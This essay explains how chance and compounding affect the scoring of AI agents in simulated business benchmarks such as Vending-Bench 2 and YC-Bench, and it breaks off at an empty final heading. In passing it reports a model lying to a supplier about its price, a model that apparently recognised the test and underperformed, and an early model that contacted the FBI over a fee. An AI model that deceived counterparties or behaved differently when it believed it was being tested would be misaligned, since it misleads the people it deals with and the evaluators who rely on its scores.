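# Evaluating AI agents in simulated businesses and markets where early luck compounds

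## What a simulated-economy test is and where chance enters it

A simulated-economy test gives an AI agent some money and a business to run inside a computer program, lets it trade for weeks, months or a year of simulated time, and scores it by what it has at the end. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the business is a vending machine in San Francisco. A language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for wholesalers, emails them to negotiate prices, and places orders. The goods reach a storage room some days later, and the model uses software tools to move them into the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weekday, the season and the weather.

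The machine's location costs $2 a day. If the model fails to pay that fee for more than ten consecutive days, it goes bankrupt and the run ends early. An agent that did nothing would last about 260 days, since its starting $500 covers the fee for the first 250. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs scores each run by its final bank balance and publishes the average of five runs. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. That is about four times what the leading model averaged in September 2026.

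### From the first Vending-Bench to its successors

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) introduced an earlier version of this task, with the same $500 and daily fee. It tested whether language models could stay coherent over a long series of easy steps. Each model had five runs, and every model derailed in some of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, it wrongly decided that the business had failed, declared it closed, and wrote to the FBI about the $2 daily fee still leaving its account. Gemini 1.5 Flash's result came from one successful run; the other four collapsed within a few days without a sale.

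Those models are long out of date, and the test has changed as well. The first version stopped after 2,000 messages, so models covered different numbers of days, and it counted unsold goods towards the score. Vending-Bench 2 runs for a fixed year and counts only money in the bank. It also adds hostile suppliers, late deliveries, refund demands, and better tools for notes and reminders. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with the test's two makers, Backlund recalled that the early models "crashed out earlier", whereas current ones get through the full year. Chance therefore largely determined whether an agent kept working at all in 2025, but in the present version it has more to do with how much a working agent earns.

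Other groups have built similar tests around other businesses. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a simulated startup for 500 days. In *Business Arena* (2026), 15 models each start with $80,000 and run ten times in the same simulated marketplace, and 51% of the runs lose money. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 and up to four online shops for a year. Ten of its ninety runs ended in bankruptcy, including two by GPT-5.5, which still had the third-highest average of the 18 models. Agents can therefore still go bankrupt in these tests, depending on how harsh the simulated economy is. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models compete to make a profit from real businesses that they devise themselves.

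### One long run is one observation

An *agent* is a language model together with its *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. Andon Labs uses the same simple harness for every model, partly to avoid favouring one of them, but its founders concede in the Latent Space interview that a model may happen to suit a particular harness by luck. Repeating the test would not reveal this kind of luck, because the harness stays the same each time.

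A *run* is one complete pass through the economy, from the first day to the last or to bankruptcy. (Anthropic calls this a "trial", and Fan and colleagues call it an "episode".) The *stake* is the money and goods the agent has at the start, and the *final balance* is the money or net assets it holds when the run ends. A *seed* is a number that fixes a program's random draws, so starting the program twice from the same seed produces the same sequence of draws. In *KiranaBench* (2026), where an agent manages a neighbourhood shop for 30 days, the seed determines who the customers and suppliers are and how much cash and stock the shop opens with, so models that run from the same seed start the month in identical conditions.

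Most older tests of language models consist of many separate questions. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right, and a mistake on one has no effect on the next. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out, and the model will score between 67% and 73% about 95 times in 100. A year of Vending-Bench 2 also contains thousands of decisions, but luck does not cancel in the same way because each decision starts from where the last one left off. What the agent pays for its first order limits how much it can stock. The stock limits what it sells in the second week, and the revenue limits what it can order in the third. This is called *path dependence*, which means that early events change which later outcomes are possible or likely. Anthropic's guide likewise treats agents as harder to test than chatbots because mistakes "can propagate and compound".

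Someone who reads all 5,000 messages of a run will learn a great deal about how the agent behaves, and may well learn things from the prices it paid or the suppliers it trusted. But the run produces only one final balance, which gives no idea how far away the next run's balance might be.

Unlike an exam score, which stops at 100%, the balance also has no upper limit. The makers of Vending-Bench count this as an advantage, since models cannot reach the top of the scale. But one very good run can greatly raise an average. If an agent makes $2,000 in each of four runs and $12,000 in a fifth, its average is $4,000, twice what it usually makes. More runs would reduce this effect, but they cost money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) raised the count to six runs per model, and a single simulated year cost between $104 and $810 in fees to the model's provider,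 depending on the model.

### Where chance enters

**The world's random events.** The first Vending-Bench calculated each day's sales from the price, the weekday, the month and the weather, and added random noise before rounding to whole cans and packets. The benchmark now also includes delayed deliveries and failing suppliers. *World luck* means differences in outcome caused by the economy's own random events. Two equally skilled agents can get different results through world luck alone if one loses its only supplier in February and the other never does.

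The model's own sampling is one source of chance. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software normally draws one at random from those probabilities. A model given the same inbox twice may therefore accept a quote the first time and haggle the second. *Model luck* means the differences in outcome that this randomness causes.

E-Commerce Bench shows how much chance in the model itself can affect results, because its designers removed nearly all other sources of chance. Demand follows a fixed formula, storms and sales promotions fall on fixed dates, and the few random numbers left in the shop simulation come from one seed that all runs share. Two runs with identical actions end with the same amount of money. Yet over five runs, Qwen3.7-Max finished with between ¥6,290 and ¥358,790, a factor of 57. The wording of suppliers' messages and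 the delivery times in their catalogues also varied and may have contributed, but most of the spread must come from the model.

In Fan and colleagues' design, differences in outcome come from the agents and not from the customers. But an agent's conduct is partly a matter of chance, so they are only half right to conclude that a difference "entirely belongs to the agent policy rather than to chance". Qwen3.7-Max averaged ¥165,000 against ¥47,000 for its predecessor, Qwen3.6-Plus, yet its worst year ended below all five of the predecessor's. A tester who ran each model once could have ranked them in the wrong order, even though demand involved no luck.

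In many of these tests, another language model answers the agent's e-mails. In the first Vending-Bench, GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies. In *KiranaBench*, a second model writes the words of customers and suppliers and also reads the e-mails that the agent sends. Fan and colleagues object that suppliers like those in Vending-Bench give highly random replies and are open to manipulation. In their own test, fixed rules set every price, and a language model only puts the decision into words. They are promoting a competing design, but their objection is sound, because if a model plays the supplier, the price of a can of cola depends partly on a random draw inside that model.

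An exchange that Andon Labs published shows how chance can enter on both sides of a negotiation. On day 6 of a run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda. It falsely told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. In another run, the agent might not have bluffed, or the simulated supplier might not have believed it. The bluff cut the price by about a quarter in the first week of the year, with 51 weeks left to profit from it.

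Rival agents introduce chance in a similar way. In *CEO Arena* (2026), eight companies share a market, most of them run by different language models, and each agent's result depends on what its competitors do. A rival that starts a price war in one run may leave prices alone in the next. For the agent under test, variation in how a supplier or competitor behaves counts as world luck because it comes from the agent's surroundings, even though it arises from sampling in another model. Unlike the weather, what these other models write is not fixed by the seed for the economy's random events alone.

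The same events can be harmless or ruinous depending on their order. In the first Vending-Bench, each use of a tool moved the clock forward by between five minutes and five hours. An agent that ordered goods received an email with an expected arrival date, and it often tried to fill the machine on the morning of that date. If the goods weren't due until later in the day, the attempt failed. Backlund and Petersson traced most of the derailed runs to what the agents did next, which was to look for somebody to fix the "error" when waiting a few hours would have solved it. An agent that happened to spend the morning on a slow task would have avoided the problem.

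The timing of gains and losses also affects how a run turns out. In E-Commerce Bench, the agent can't withdraw revenue until nine days after shipment, and no run received any before day 15. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt twice, both times on day 17, before any revenue had arrived. It would probably have survived the same overspending in July, when nine days' worth of sales would always have been about to pay out. Timing isn't a third kind of luck, because it is world luck when the simulation randomly sets the delivery hour and model luck when the agent happens to order too much in its first week. But because timing matters, adding up a run's good and bad events is a poor way to judge how the run went.

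### Two agents, $9,000 and $6,000

Suppose that agent A ends its year with $9,000 and agent B with $6,000. Before calling A the better shopkeeper, a careful reader would check whether both started with the same amount of money, faced the same weather, suppliers and rivals, and ran for the same number of days. The ranking could also change if each agent repeated the year. If two more runs leave A with $3,500 and $5,000, and B with $6,400 and $5,800, B now has the higher average, $6,067 to A's $5,833. Three runs each are too few to call B better either. A may have found a cheap supplier in the first week of its good year and never found one again. Or A may gamble, in which case the wide spread in its results reflects how it runs the business, and an employer would want to know that.

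Running a test many times does not remove every reason to doubt its result. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test, recalled the original paper, placed only small orders that earned no wholesale discount, and came twelfth. A similarly low balance might recur in every run and still be weak evidence of how the model would manage a shop it believed was real.

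For A and B, we want to know how much of the $3,000 gap would remain if both agents repeated the simulated year many times, in the same world and in others. We also need to know how many of those runs we would have to pay for before we could trust the answer.

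## How early luck grows into a large final difference

The way money turns into more money in the simulated economy determines how much a lucky first week can add to a $3,000 gap between two agents. Suppose an agent starts with $500 and gets a $250 windfall on day one. In the simplest kind of economy, its business earns $400 a month regardless of how much the agent owns. The agent ends the year with $5,300 without the windfall and $5,550 with it, so the difference is still $250.

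Suppose the agent puts all its money into stock and earns 20% a month on it. Over twelve months, its money grows by a factor of 1.2 to the power of 12, or about 8.9. A stake of $500 becomes $4,458, and one of $750 becomes $6,687. The gap has grown from $250 to $2,229, but the lucky agent still has one and a half times as much as the other, as it did at the start.

In other economies, having more money also makes it grow faster, which economists call *increasing returns*. Suppose an agent's money grows by 20% a month while it has less than $1,000, and by 30% once it has more, because it can then order in bulk. If it starts with $500, it passes $1,000 after four months and has $8,457 after a year. If it starts with $750, 1.5 times as much, it passes $1,000 after two months and has $14,889 after a year, 1.76 times as much.

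Under proportional growth, early luck matters more than late luck only when luck is measured in dollars. An agent that grows its $500 to $4,458 and then gains 50% on the last day ends with $6,687, the same as if it had gained 50% on the first day, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. A $250 gain on day one raises the final balance by 50%, because the agent has only $500 at the time. At the end of the year, the same $250 adds less than 6%.

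| Economy | No luck | $250 on day one (a 50% gain) | $250 on the last day | 50% gain on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: $400 a month | $5,300 | $5,550 | $5,550 | $7,950 |
| Proportional: 20% a month | $4,458 | $6,687 | $4,708 | $6,687 |
| Increasing returns: 20%, then 30% above $1,000 | $8,457 | $14,889 | $8,707 | $12,686 |

A 50% gain is worth more early than late only in the bottom row. Early luck outweighs late luck of the same percentage only if the agent's position changes what can happen to it afterwards. A richer agent might grow faster, get access to better customers, or survive a bad month that would bankrupt a poorer one.

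Most simulated businesses mix these kinds of growth. A vending machine holds only so many cans, and only so many people walk past it, so its profits probably grow in proportion to its owner's money at first and then level off. If money grows by 20% a month up to $2,000 and by a flat $400 a month after that, the $250 windfall helps the owner reach $2,000 sooner, by 2.2 months. By the end of the year this is worth about $890, more than the windfall but much less than $2,229.

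### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is a simple model of how early chance can have a permanent effect. The urn begins with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* reports that the proportion of black balls settles to a fixed but random value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

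The chance that the first two draws are both black is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, because a black first draw leaves two black balls and one red in the urn. The chance that both are red is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The same pattern holds for longer runs, so after 100 draws every possible number of black draws, from 0 to 100, is equally likely. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, by contrast, the number of heads is nearly always between 40 and 60.

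*Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), a textbook, plots several runs of the urn and observes that the first handful of draws essentially determine the long-run share. The first *n* draws settle a fraction *n*/(*n* + 2) of the variance in the final share, which is a third after one draw, half after two and 83% after ten. (Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how much runs differ.) Knowing the share after ten draws would let someone predict that run's final share very well, but would not help them predict the result if the urn started again.

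Early draws matter so much because every draw adds one ball, however full the urn is. The first added ball makes up a third of the balls in the urn, while the thousandth makes up about a thousandth. In this respect the urn resembles the $250 windfall under proportional growth.

With stronger feedback, one colour takes over completely. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) covers urns in which the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to a power of the number of balls of that colour. If the power is two, two black balls and one red give black a 4/5 chance instead of 2/3, and from some point on every new ball has the same colour. If the power is one half, the shares even out at half each. The ordinary urn, with a power of one, lies on the boundary between these cases, and only the stronger version has increasing returns in the full sense. Ermoliev, Arthur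 and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, studied a wide class of such systems, in which early random fluctuations select one of several possible outcomes.

The rules of a simulated business often include some effects that increase an early lead and others that reduce it. In Chen and colleagues' startup simulation, a better reputation brings in new customers faster, and existing customers bring in more. But each group of customers can become saturated, and competitors catch up when the agent improves its product. Even a very large lead can disappear: GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through its best complete run and finished with $33,000. The rules alone are therefore not enough to tell whether early luck will grow or fade.

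### Bankruptcy

Bankruptcy is the most drastic way an agent's position can matter, because no run recovers from it. Suppose a business is equally likely to gain or lose $100 each week and closes when it has no money left. If it starts with $500, it has about a 49% chance of closing within a year. If it starts with $1,000, the chance is about 17%. An extra $500 in the first week therefore saves many such businesses, but the same amount in the last week saves very few, because nearly all the businesses that fail during the year have already closed.

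Chen and colleagues ended a run as soon as the company's cash fell below zero. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times from the same seed. In one run it turned $1 million into $11.31 million, the second-best result of any model, and in the other two it went bankrupt around day 190. The results may differ this much simply because the model takes large risks.

Some designers let agents recover from bad luck. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts each agent in charge of a football club for 20 simulated years. An agent that goes insolvent or loses its job can start again up to three times, and each restart cuts its score by a fifth. A few unlucky seasons then lower its score but do not decide the whole result.

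### Why the mean can mislead

When gains and losses multiply, the average result can be very different from the typical one. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) uses the example of a coin toss that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the mean wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round and reaches 2.65 times the starting stake after 20 rounds.

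But a player who gets ten heads and ten tails ends up with 1.5¹⁰ × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.35 of the stake, which is also the median result. Only a quarter of players finish with more than they started with, and 13% beat the mean. The luckiest 2%, who get at least 15 heads, hold almost half of all the money. A tester who looks at five players has a 90% chance of seeing none from this group.

Multiplying a player's wealth by a number adds that number's logarithm to the logarithm of the wealth. Heads adds 0.405 and tails subtracts 0.511, so the logarithm falls by an average of 0.053 a round. The typical player therefore loses about 5% of their wealth each round, while the group's mean wealth grows by 5%. *Dynamical Optimization Theory of a Diversified Portfolio* shows that the mean outgrows the median in every random process of this kind, and that extremely rare events produce the difference.

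The mean is still the right number for some purposes. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) points out that it is relevant to an individual who belongs to a large group that shares its resources, or whose gains add up instead of multiplying. A company that ran a thousand AI shops and pooled the profits would reasonably care about the mean, while the owner of one shop would learn more from the median. The average a benchmark reports should depend on which of them it is meant to inform.

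### Markets with human customers

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models increasing returns in a market where buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies that improve with use. Half the buyers lean towards technology A and half towards B.

In a numerical example from Puffert's *Path Dependence*, buyers get a payoff of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, plus 1 for every ten people who already use whichever one they choose. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, even people who prefer B are better off with A, so everybody chooses A from then on. Until one side is that far ahead, the lead moves up and down like the running score in a series of coin tosses, so nobody can predict which side will win. It takes about 440 buyers on average for one side to get far enough ahead.

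Arthur compared this with markets without increasing returns. If the technologies did not improve with use, the lead would still vary at random, but market shares would approach half each as the number of buyers grew. If the technologies became worse value as they spread, buyers would keep switching to whichever was behind. Only increasing returns make a chance lead permanent. Arthur pointed out in 1983, and again in the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), that the winner is not necessarily the better technology.

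Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, objected that the buyers in Arthur's model do not look ahead. In Puffert's account of their argument, the owner of a better technology can sell it below cost until enough people use it, then make the money back later. An AI agent can also plan its way out of a bad start, for instance by saving up for the first bulk order. So luck does not necessarily decide who wins under increasing returns, because good agents will recover more often than bad ones. Puffert replies that people often cannot foresee which path will pay off. An agent in a market it has never seen before often cannot foresee this either.

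Much of this dispute has been about whether the QWERTY keyboard won by accident, which is hard to settle partly because the typewriter market has only one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), got around this problem by creating a market with several histories. They built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", each starting with zero downloads, and also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song.

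*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) describes a music-download experiment that was run twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a random arrangement, and visitors who could see the download counts had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song. The second time, the site listed songs in order of popularity, and the chance rose to almost 50%. Downloads also became more unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song has them all, ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds of the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. It was 0.19 among visitors to the second experiment who could not see any counts.

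The same song could also do well in one world and badly in another. The gap between a song's market shares in two worlds was about 50% larger in the second experiment, although this increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Quality, measured by the choices of visitors who saw no counts, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for songs in between.

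A song's average success over the eight worlds was strongly related to its appeal, so averaging over repeated runs does recover some information about quality. This is encouraging for testing AI agents, but among the most appealing songs, small differences in appeal went with much larger differences in average success. If the same holds in a simulated economy with increasing returns, an agent that earns twice as much on average may be only slightly better.

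*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a more direct test, with 12,207 participants. The researchers inverted the popularity ranking, so that unpopular songs looked popular and vice versa. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though not for the market as a whole. These experiments probably overstate how much early luck matters to a capable agent, because an agent can respond to a bad start and a song cannot.

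### YC-Bench

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has increasing returns built into its rules. Each of 12 models received $200,000 and a simulated startup with eight employees to run for a year. The agent picks contracts from a marketplace, assigns employees to them, and pays salaries every month. It goes bankrupt if its funds fall below zero.

Six clients offer the contracts. Each success increases a client's trust in the company, and once a client fully trusts the company, each contract from that client takes half as much work. Some contracts are open only to companies the client already trusts. Completed work also raises the company's prestige, which gives it access to better-paid contracts. An agent that concentrates on one or two clients can soon finish more contracts a month, which earns it still more trust.

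However, every completed contract raises the pay of the employees who worked on it by 1%. An agent that spreads its work over many clients therefore pays higher wages without much reduction in the work required. About a third of the clients are traps. They offer good money, but once the agent accepts a contract, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet.

He and colleagues ran each of 12 models on three seeds, for 36 runs in total. The models' average balances began to separate after about 60 days. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million and GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Seven models ended with less money on average than they started with, and 14 runs ended in bankruptcy.

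The early lead seems to feed on itself, as in a Pólya urn, but He and colleagues have good reasons to think that much of it came from skill. They found similar differences between the models on all three seeds. The three leaders accepted contracts from trap clients at a quarter of the rate of the next-best model, and they wrote down rules for avoiding those clients. Opus had usually identified the trap clients by about its 25th turn. On this reading, trust and prestige made the results of good decisions visible by day 60 and then enlarged them, rather than turning luck into money.

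The bankruptcies alone are weak support for this view. If the 14 bankruptcies had been spread at random across the 36 runs, two or three models would have had none, and four actually had none. The balances are more convincing. None of the three leaders went bankrupt on any seed, whereas if early luck were the main cause, the same model would sometimes finish among the leaders and sometimes go bankrupt, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Chen and colleagues' simulation.

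Chance still affected each model's results. Opus made $750,000 on one seed, so its other two runs averaged about $1.53 million. He and colleagues trace the weaker result to the second half of the year, when the agent accepted a contract from a client it had already blacklisted and failed nine legitimate contracts. The largest difference they describe between runs of the best model therefore seems to have come from late events. That difference is far larger than the $60,000 gap between Opus and GLM-5, whose order could easily change with more runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged $103,000 but went bankrupt twice, so its one surviving run must have made roughly $300,000. None of its three runs ended near the average, which corresponds to losing half the company's money.

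### How to tell which kind of growth an economy has

Balances from repeated runs can help show how an economy grows. Comparing runs of the same agent is important because differences in skill between agents also widen the gaps over time, which can look like increasing returns. Plotting the balances on a logarithmic scale also helps, because equal distances then represent equal percentage differences.

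| Across runs of one agent | Flat income | Proportional growth | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of balances on a log scale | Shrinks after the first weeks | Doubles when the time quadruples | Grows faster, or the runs split into groups |
| A 10% lead on day 60 becomes, on average | A smaller percentage lead | A 10% lead | A larger percentage lead |
| Correlation of day-60 with final balance | About 0.4 | About 0.4 | Higher |

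The entries for flat and proportional growth assume that each day's luck is independent of the last. Under proportional growth, the spread on day 240 should be about twice the spread on day 60. Similarly, in the coin-toss game, the standard deviation of the log of wealth roughly doubles, from 1.02 after five rounds to 2.05 after 20. With flat income, the random gains and losses become small compared with the growing balance, so the percentage differences between runs shrink.

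The correlation of 0.4 is the square root of 60/365, the first 60 days' share of the year. Some correlation is inevitable because those days are part of the final result, so a modest positive value is not a sign of increasing returns. A much higher value means that early events kept affecting the result. The cause could be trust and reputation, or a strategy that the agent chose in its first week and stuck to.

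Bankrupt runs need separate treatment, since zero has no logarithm. Leaving them out would make the economy look less harsh than it is, so a tester should report how many there were and when each went bankrupt. With only five runs, all of these signs are unreliable. Restarting an agent from a saved state with more or less money is a more direct test.

On one seed of Wang and colleagues' *FM-Bench*, the models' early ranks predicted their final ranks poorly. The correlation between the two was only 0.19 after five of the 20 years, and it reached 0.78 by year 15. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished 12th of 15. If luck had simply accumulated, the correlation after five years would have been about 0.5, but with 15 models on one seed, 0.19 is not clearly lower than that.

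A weak correlation does not prove that the early years were unimportant, either. Youth training and better facilities cost a club money immediately but improve its results only years later, so an agent that invests well may look mediocre at first. Whether a lead lasts also depends on the rivals. Against clubs run by fixed scripts, the four highest-scoring runs kept the league title until year 20. When 15 models and one scripted manager shared a league, the champion kept its title in only 2 of 19 seasons, because the other clubs bid for the leader's players. This comparison rests on one shared league, but it suggests that the same business can have increasing returns against passive competitors and lose them when competitors respond.

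## Choosing the score and the length of the run

A tester should decide who the result is for before choosing a score. The mean final balance suits a company that pools the profits of many shops, and the median suits the owner of one shop. A bank that lends to that owner needs to know how often the agent goes broke. All three could rightly choose different agents from the same list of final balances.

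For the company, the fees it pays to the model's provider matter too. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 on Vending-Bench 2 and GPT-6 Sol $14,428, a lead of $1,087 for Astra. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, which cuts the lead to $381. (This treats simulated dollars as real ones, which is fair only if a real machine would earn about as much.)

Some testers want to know the most money an agent could make. Backlund and Petersson built the first Vending-Bench partly to measure whether models can acquire capital, since an AI would need money in many of the scenarios in which it becomes dangerous. Although one failure shows very little, one success is enough to show that something is possible, so a low average is little reassurance if one run in fifty makes a fortune. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor,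 Kirgis and colleagues also distinguish average performance from the best an agent can do with ample resources and some human help past incidental obstacles. In their first test, an agent got a simple iPhone app into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, and a human had to step in once.

### Five balances and seven scores

Suppose an agent starts five runs with $500 each and ends them with $0, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $16,000. A second agent ends every run with $4,000. Which agent is better depends on the score.

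| Score | How to compute it | First agent | Ahead of the steady agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Sum of balances ÷ number of runs | $5,000 | Yes |
| Median | Middle balance | $3,000 | No |
| Geometric mean | Fifth root of the product of the five balances | $0 | No |
| 10th percentile | Balance that a tenth of runs fall below | $0 or $800 | No |
| Bankruptcy rate | Bankrupt runs ÷ number of runs | 20% | No |
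| Mean of survivors | Sum of balances ÷ number of surviving runs | $6,250 | Yes |
| Maximum | Largest balance | $16,000 | Yes |

The arithmetic mean minus the stake estimates expected profit. The mean rewards rare large wins, and with few runs, one win can account for almost all of it. Without the $16,000 run, the first agent's mean would be $2,250.

The median avoids that problem, but it doesn't reflect how good the best runs are or how bad the worst ones are. If the $2,000 run had gone bankrupt as well, the agent would have failed in two of its five runs, and its median would still be $3,000.

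A low quantile such as the 10th percentile rewards an agent for avoiding disasters, but it needs many runs. With only five, no balance has exactly a tenth of the runs below it, so one convention gives the lowest balance, $0, while a common spreadsheet formula interpolates between the two lowest and gives $800. Many testers report the worst run instead, but that result depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 10% chance of bankruptcy in each run has a 41% chance of going bankrupt at least once in five runs.

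In the first Vending-Bench, a person ran the simulated machine once, for five hours, and finished with $844, more than any model made in its worst run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best worst run of the models, at $476. Backlund and Petersson point out that each model had five chances to do badly, while the human had one. Comparing best runs instead favors agents with more runs, since they have more chances to get lucky.

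The mean of survivors is the most misleading of the seven, because it can rise when an agent does worse. If the $2,000 run had ended in bankruptcy, the survivors' mean would have risen from $6,250 to $7,667. It is useful only when reported with the bankruptcy rate.

### Why one zero destroys a geometric mean

The geometric mean belongs with the log growth rate, which for a single run is

g = ln(final balance ÷ stake) ÷ length of the run.

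A run that turns $500 into $3,000 in a year has a log growth rate of ln 6, or about 1.79 a year. Averaging this rate over several runs of equal length and converting back to dollars gives the geometric mean of the final balances. The score rewards steady growth because equal ratios count equally, so going from $2,000 to $4,000 counts for as much as going from $4,000 to $8,000.

On a logarithmic score, each halving of an agent's money subtracts the same amount, whether the agent goes from $2 to $1 or from $1 to 50 cents. The score has no lower limit, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A single bankruptcy in a thousand runs therefore makes the geometric mean zero, the same as for an agent that goes bankrupt every time, although nobody hiring an agent would consider the two equally bad.

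One repair is to replace every zero with a small floor. This assumes that going bankrupt is exactly as bad as finishing with that amount, and the choice of floor can change which agent ranks higher. With a floor of $1, the first agent's five balances have a geometric mean of $826, so a third agent that always finished with $1,500 would beat it. With a floor of $100, the mean rises to $2,074 and the third agent would lose.

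Another repair is a shifted logarithm. The tester adds a constant to every balance, takes the geometric mean, and subtracts the constant. Adding the $500 stake gives $2,679, and adding $1 gives $825. This method assumes that the agent's owner has that much money where the agent can't lose it. A tester can defend a particular constant more easily than a particular floor, because the constant at least describes somebody's finances. As the constant grows, the result approaches the arithmetic mean, which makes sense because a rich owner can reasonably care only about expected profit.

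A two-part report, which gives bankruptcies separately from the balances of the surviving runs, avoids having to choose a penalty for bankruptcy. In this example, it would list one bankruptcy in five runs and a geometric mean of $4,427 among the other four. It does not always produce a ranking, since one agent may go bankrupt less often and another earn more when it survives. For most benchmarks the two-part report still seems the best choice, with the raw balances underneath so that readers can apply their own penalty.

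Andon Labs lets readers of the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard switch between the arithmetic and the geometric mean. The difference between the two, as a fraction of the arithmetic mean, is roughly ½ × (standard deviation / arithmetic mean)², so the switch can only reorder models with similar averages and different spreads. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 third with $10,937 ± $1,181.

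If the ± figures are standard errors over five runs, the geometric means should be about $10,400 for Opus 5 and $10,700 for Opus 4.7, and the two would swap places. GPT-5.6 Terra, in tenth place, would also pass GPT-5.5, but GPT-6 Astra would stay first. If the figures are standard deviations, no model in the top ten should change rank.

The choice has larger effects near the bottom of the table. Grok 4.3 averaged $35 from its $500 stake, so every run must have lost most of the money. For a model like that, tiny differences in the final balance can change the geometric mean a lot. If one run of five ends with $1.50 instead of one cent, the geometric mean nearly triples.

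### The dispute over log wealth

Some people hold that a rational agent ought to maximize the log growth rate. The idea goes back to John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, who in 1956 analysed a gambler who bets repeatedly and reinvests the winnings.

Suppose a gambler wins 60% of even-money bets. Betting everything every time gives the highest expected wealth, which grows by 20% a round and reaches 38 times the starting wealth after 20 rounds. But the gambler has only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of having any money left by then. Kelly's rule, which maximizes the average log growth rate, is in this case to bet 20% of current wealth each time. A typical gambler who follows it has about 1.5 times the starting wealth after 20 rounds and, given enough rounds, will almost certainly end up ahead of one who follows any substantially different strategy.

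The logarithm appears in Kelly's work because, when winnings multiply, the average log growth rate converges over many rounds. Kelly did not claim that people value money logarithmically. The physicist Ole Peters has built a more general argument on this. Peters argues that because an individual lives through only one history, they should care about how fast their wealth grows over time, not its expected value across all possible histories. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, which Peters wrote with Murray Gell-Mann, applies this argument to gambles whose gains multiply and to gambles whose gains add up.

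The economist Paul Samuelson accepted Kelly's mathematics, but in 1971 he called it a "fallacy" to conclude that everybody should maximize the geometric mean, and he made the case again in 1979. He argued that "almost certainly ahead" leaves out how far ahead or behind. Somebody willing to accept a tiny chance of an enormous fortune makes no mistake by betting more than Kelly advises.

A more cautious gambler who bets less is not making a mistake either. Following Kelly's rule is fairly risky, and in the example it gives the gambler a 40% to 50% chance of seeing the stake fall to half at some point. In a related objection to Peters, the economists Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied in 2020 that the standard theory of choice under risk does not depend on the assumption about averages over time that Peters attributes to it.

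Samuelson seems right about what people should want. The logarithm expresses one attitude to risk, and nobody has to adopt it because of a theorem about the long run. Kelly and Peters are right that an average over many runs can be a poor guide to what one owner will experience, but a median would also show the owner what to expect. Even by Peters's argument, plain dollars are the right unit when income is flat, as it is for a vending machine that already sells as much as passers-by will buy, because gains then add up instead of compounding.

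Ranking agents by log growth can also be unfair to them. The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 set the goal of maximizing the bank balance and state that only the final balance counts. Suppose an agent is offered a deal that is equally likely to double its money or lose 60% of it. Accepting raises the expected balance by 20% and lowers the geometric mean by about 11%. On the most natural reading of its instructions, the agent should accept, but a tester who ranks agents by log growth will mark it down for doing so. Testers who want caution can ask for it, for example by writing in the prompt that bankruptcy is unacceptable or that the typical result matters most. Without such a prompt, testers can fairly use the geometric mean to describe how an agent's results are distributed, but not to judge how well it did its job.

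### How long to run, and when to stop

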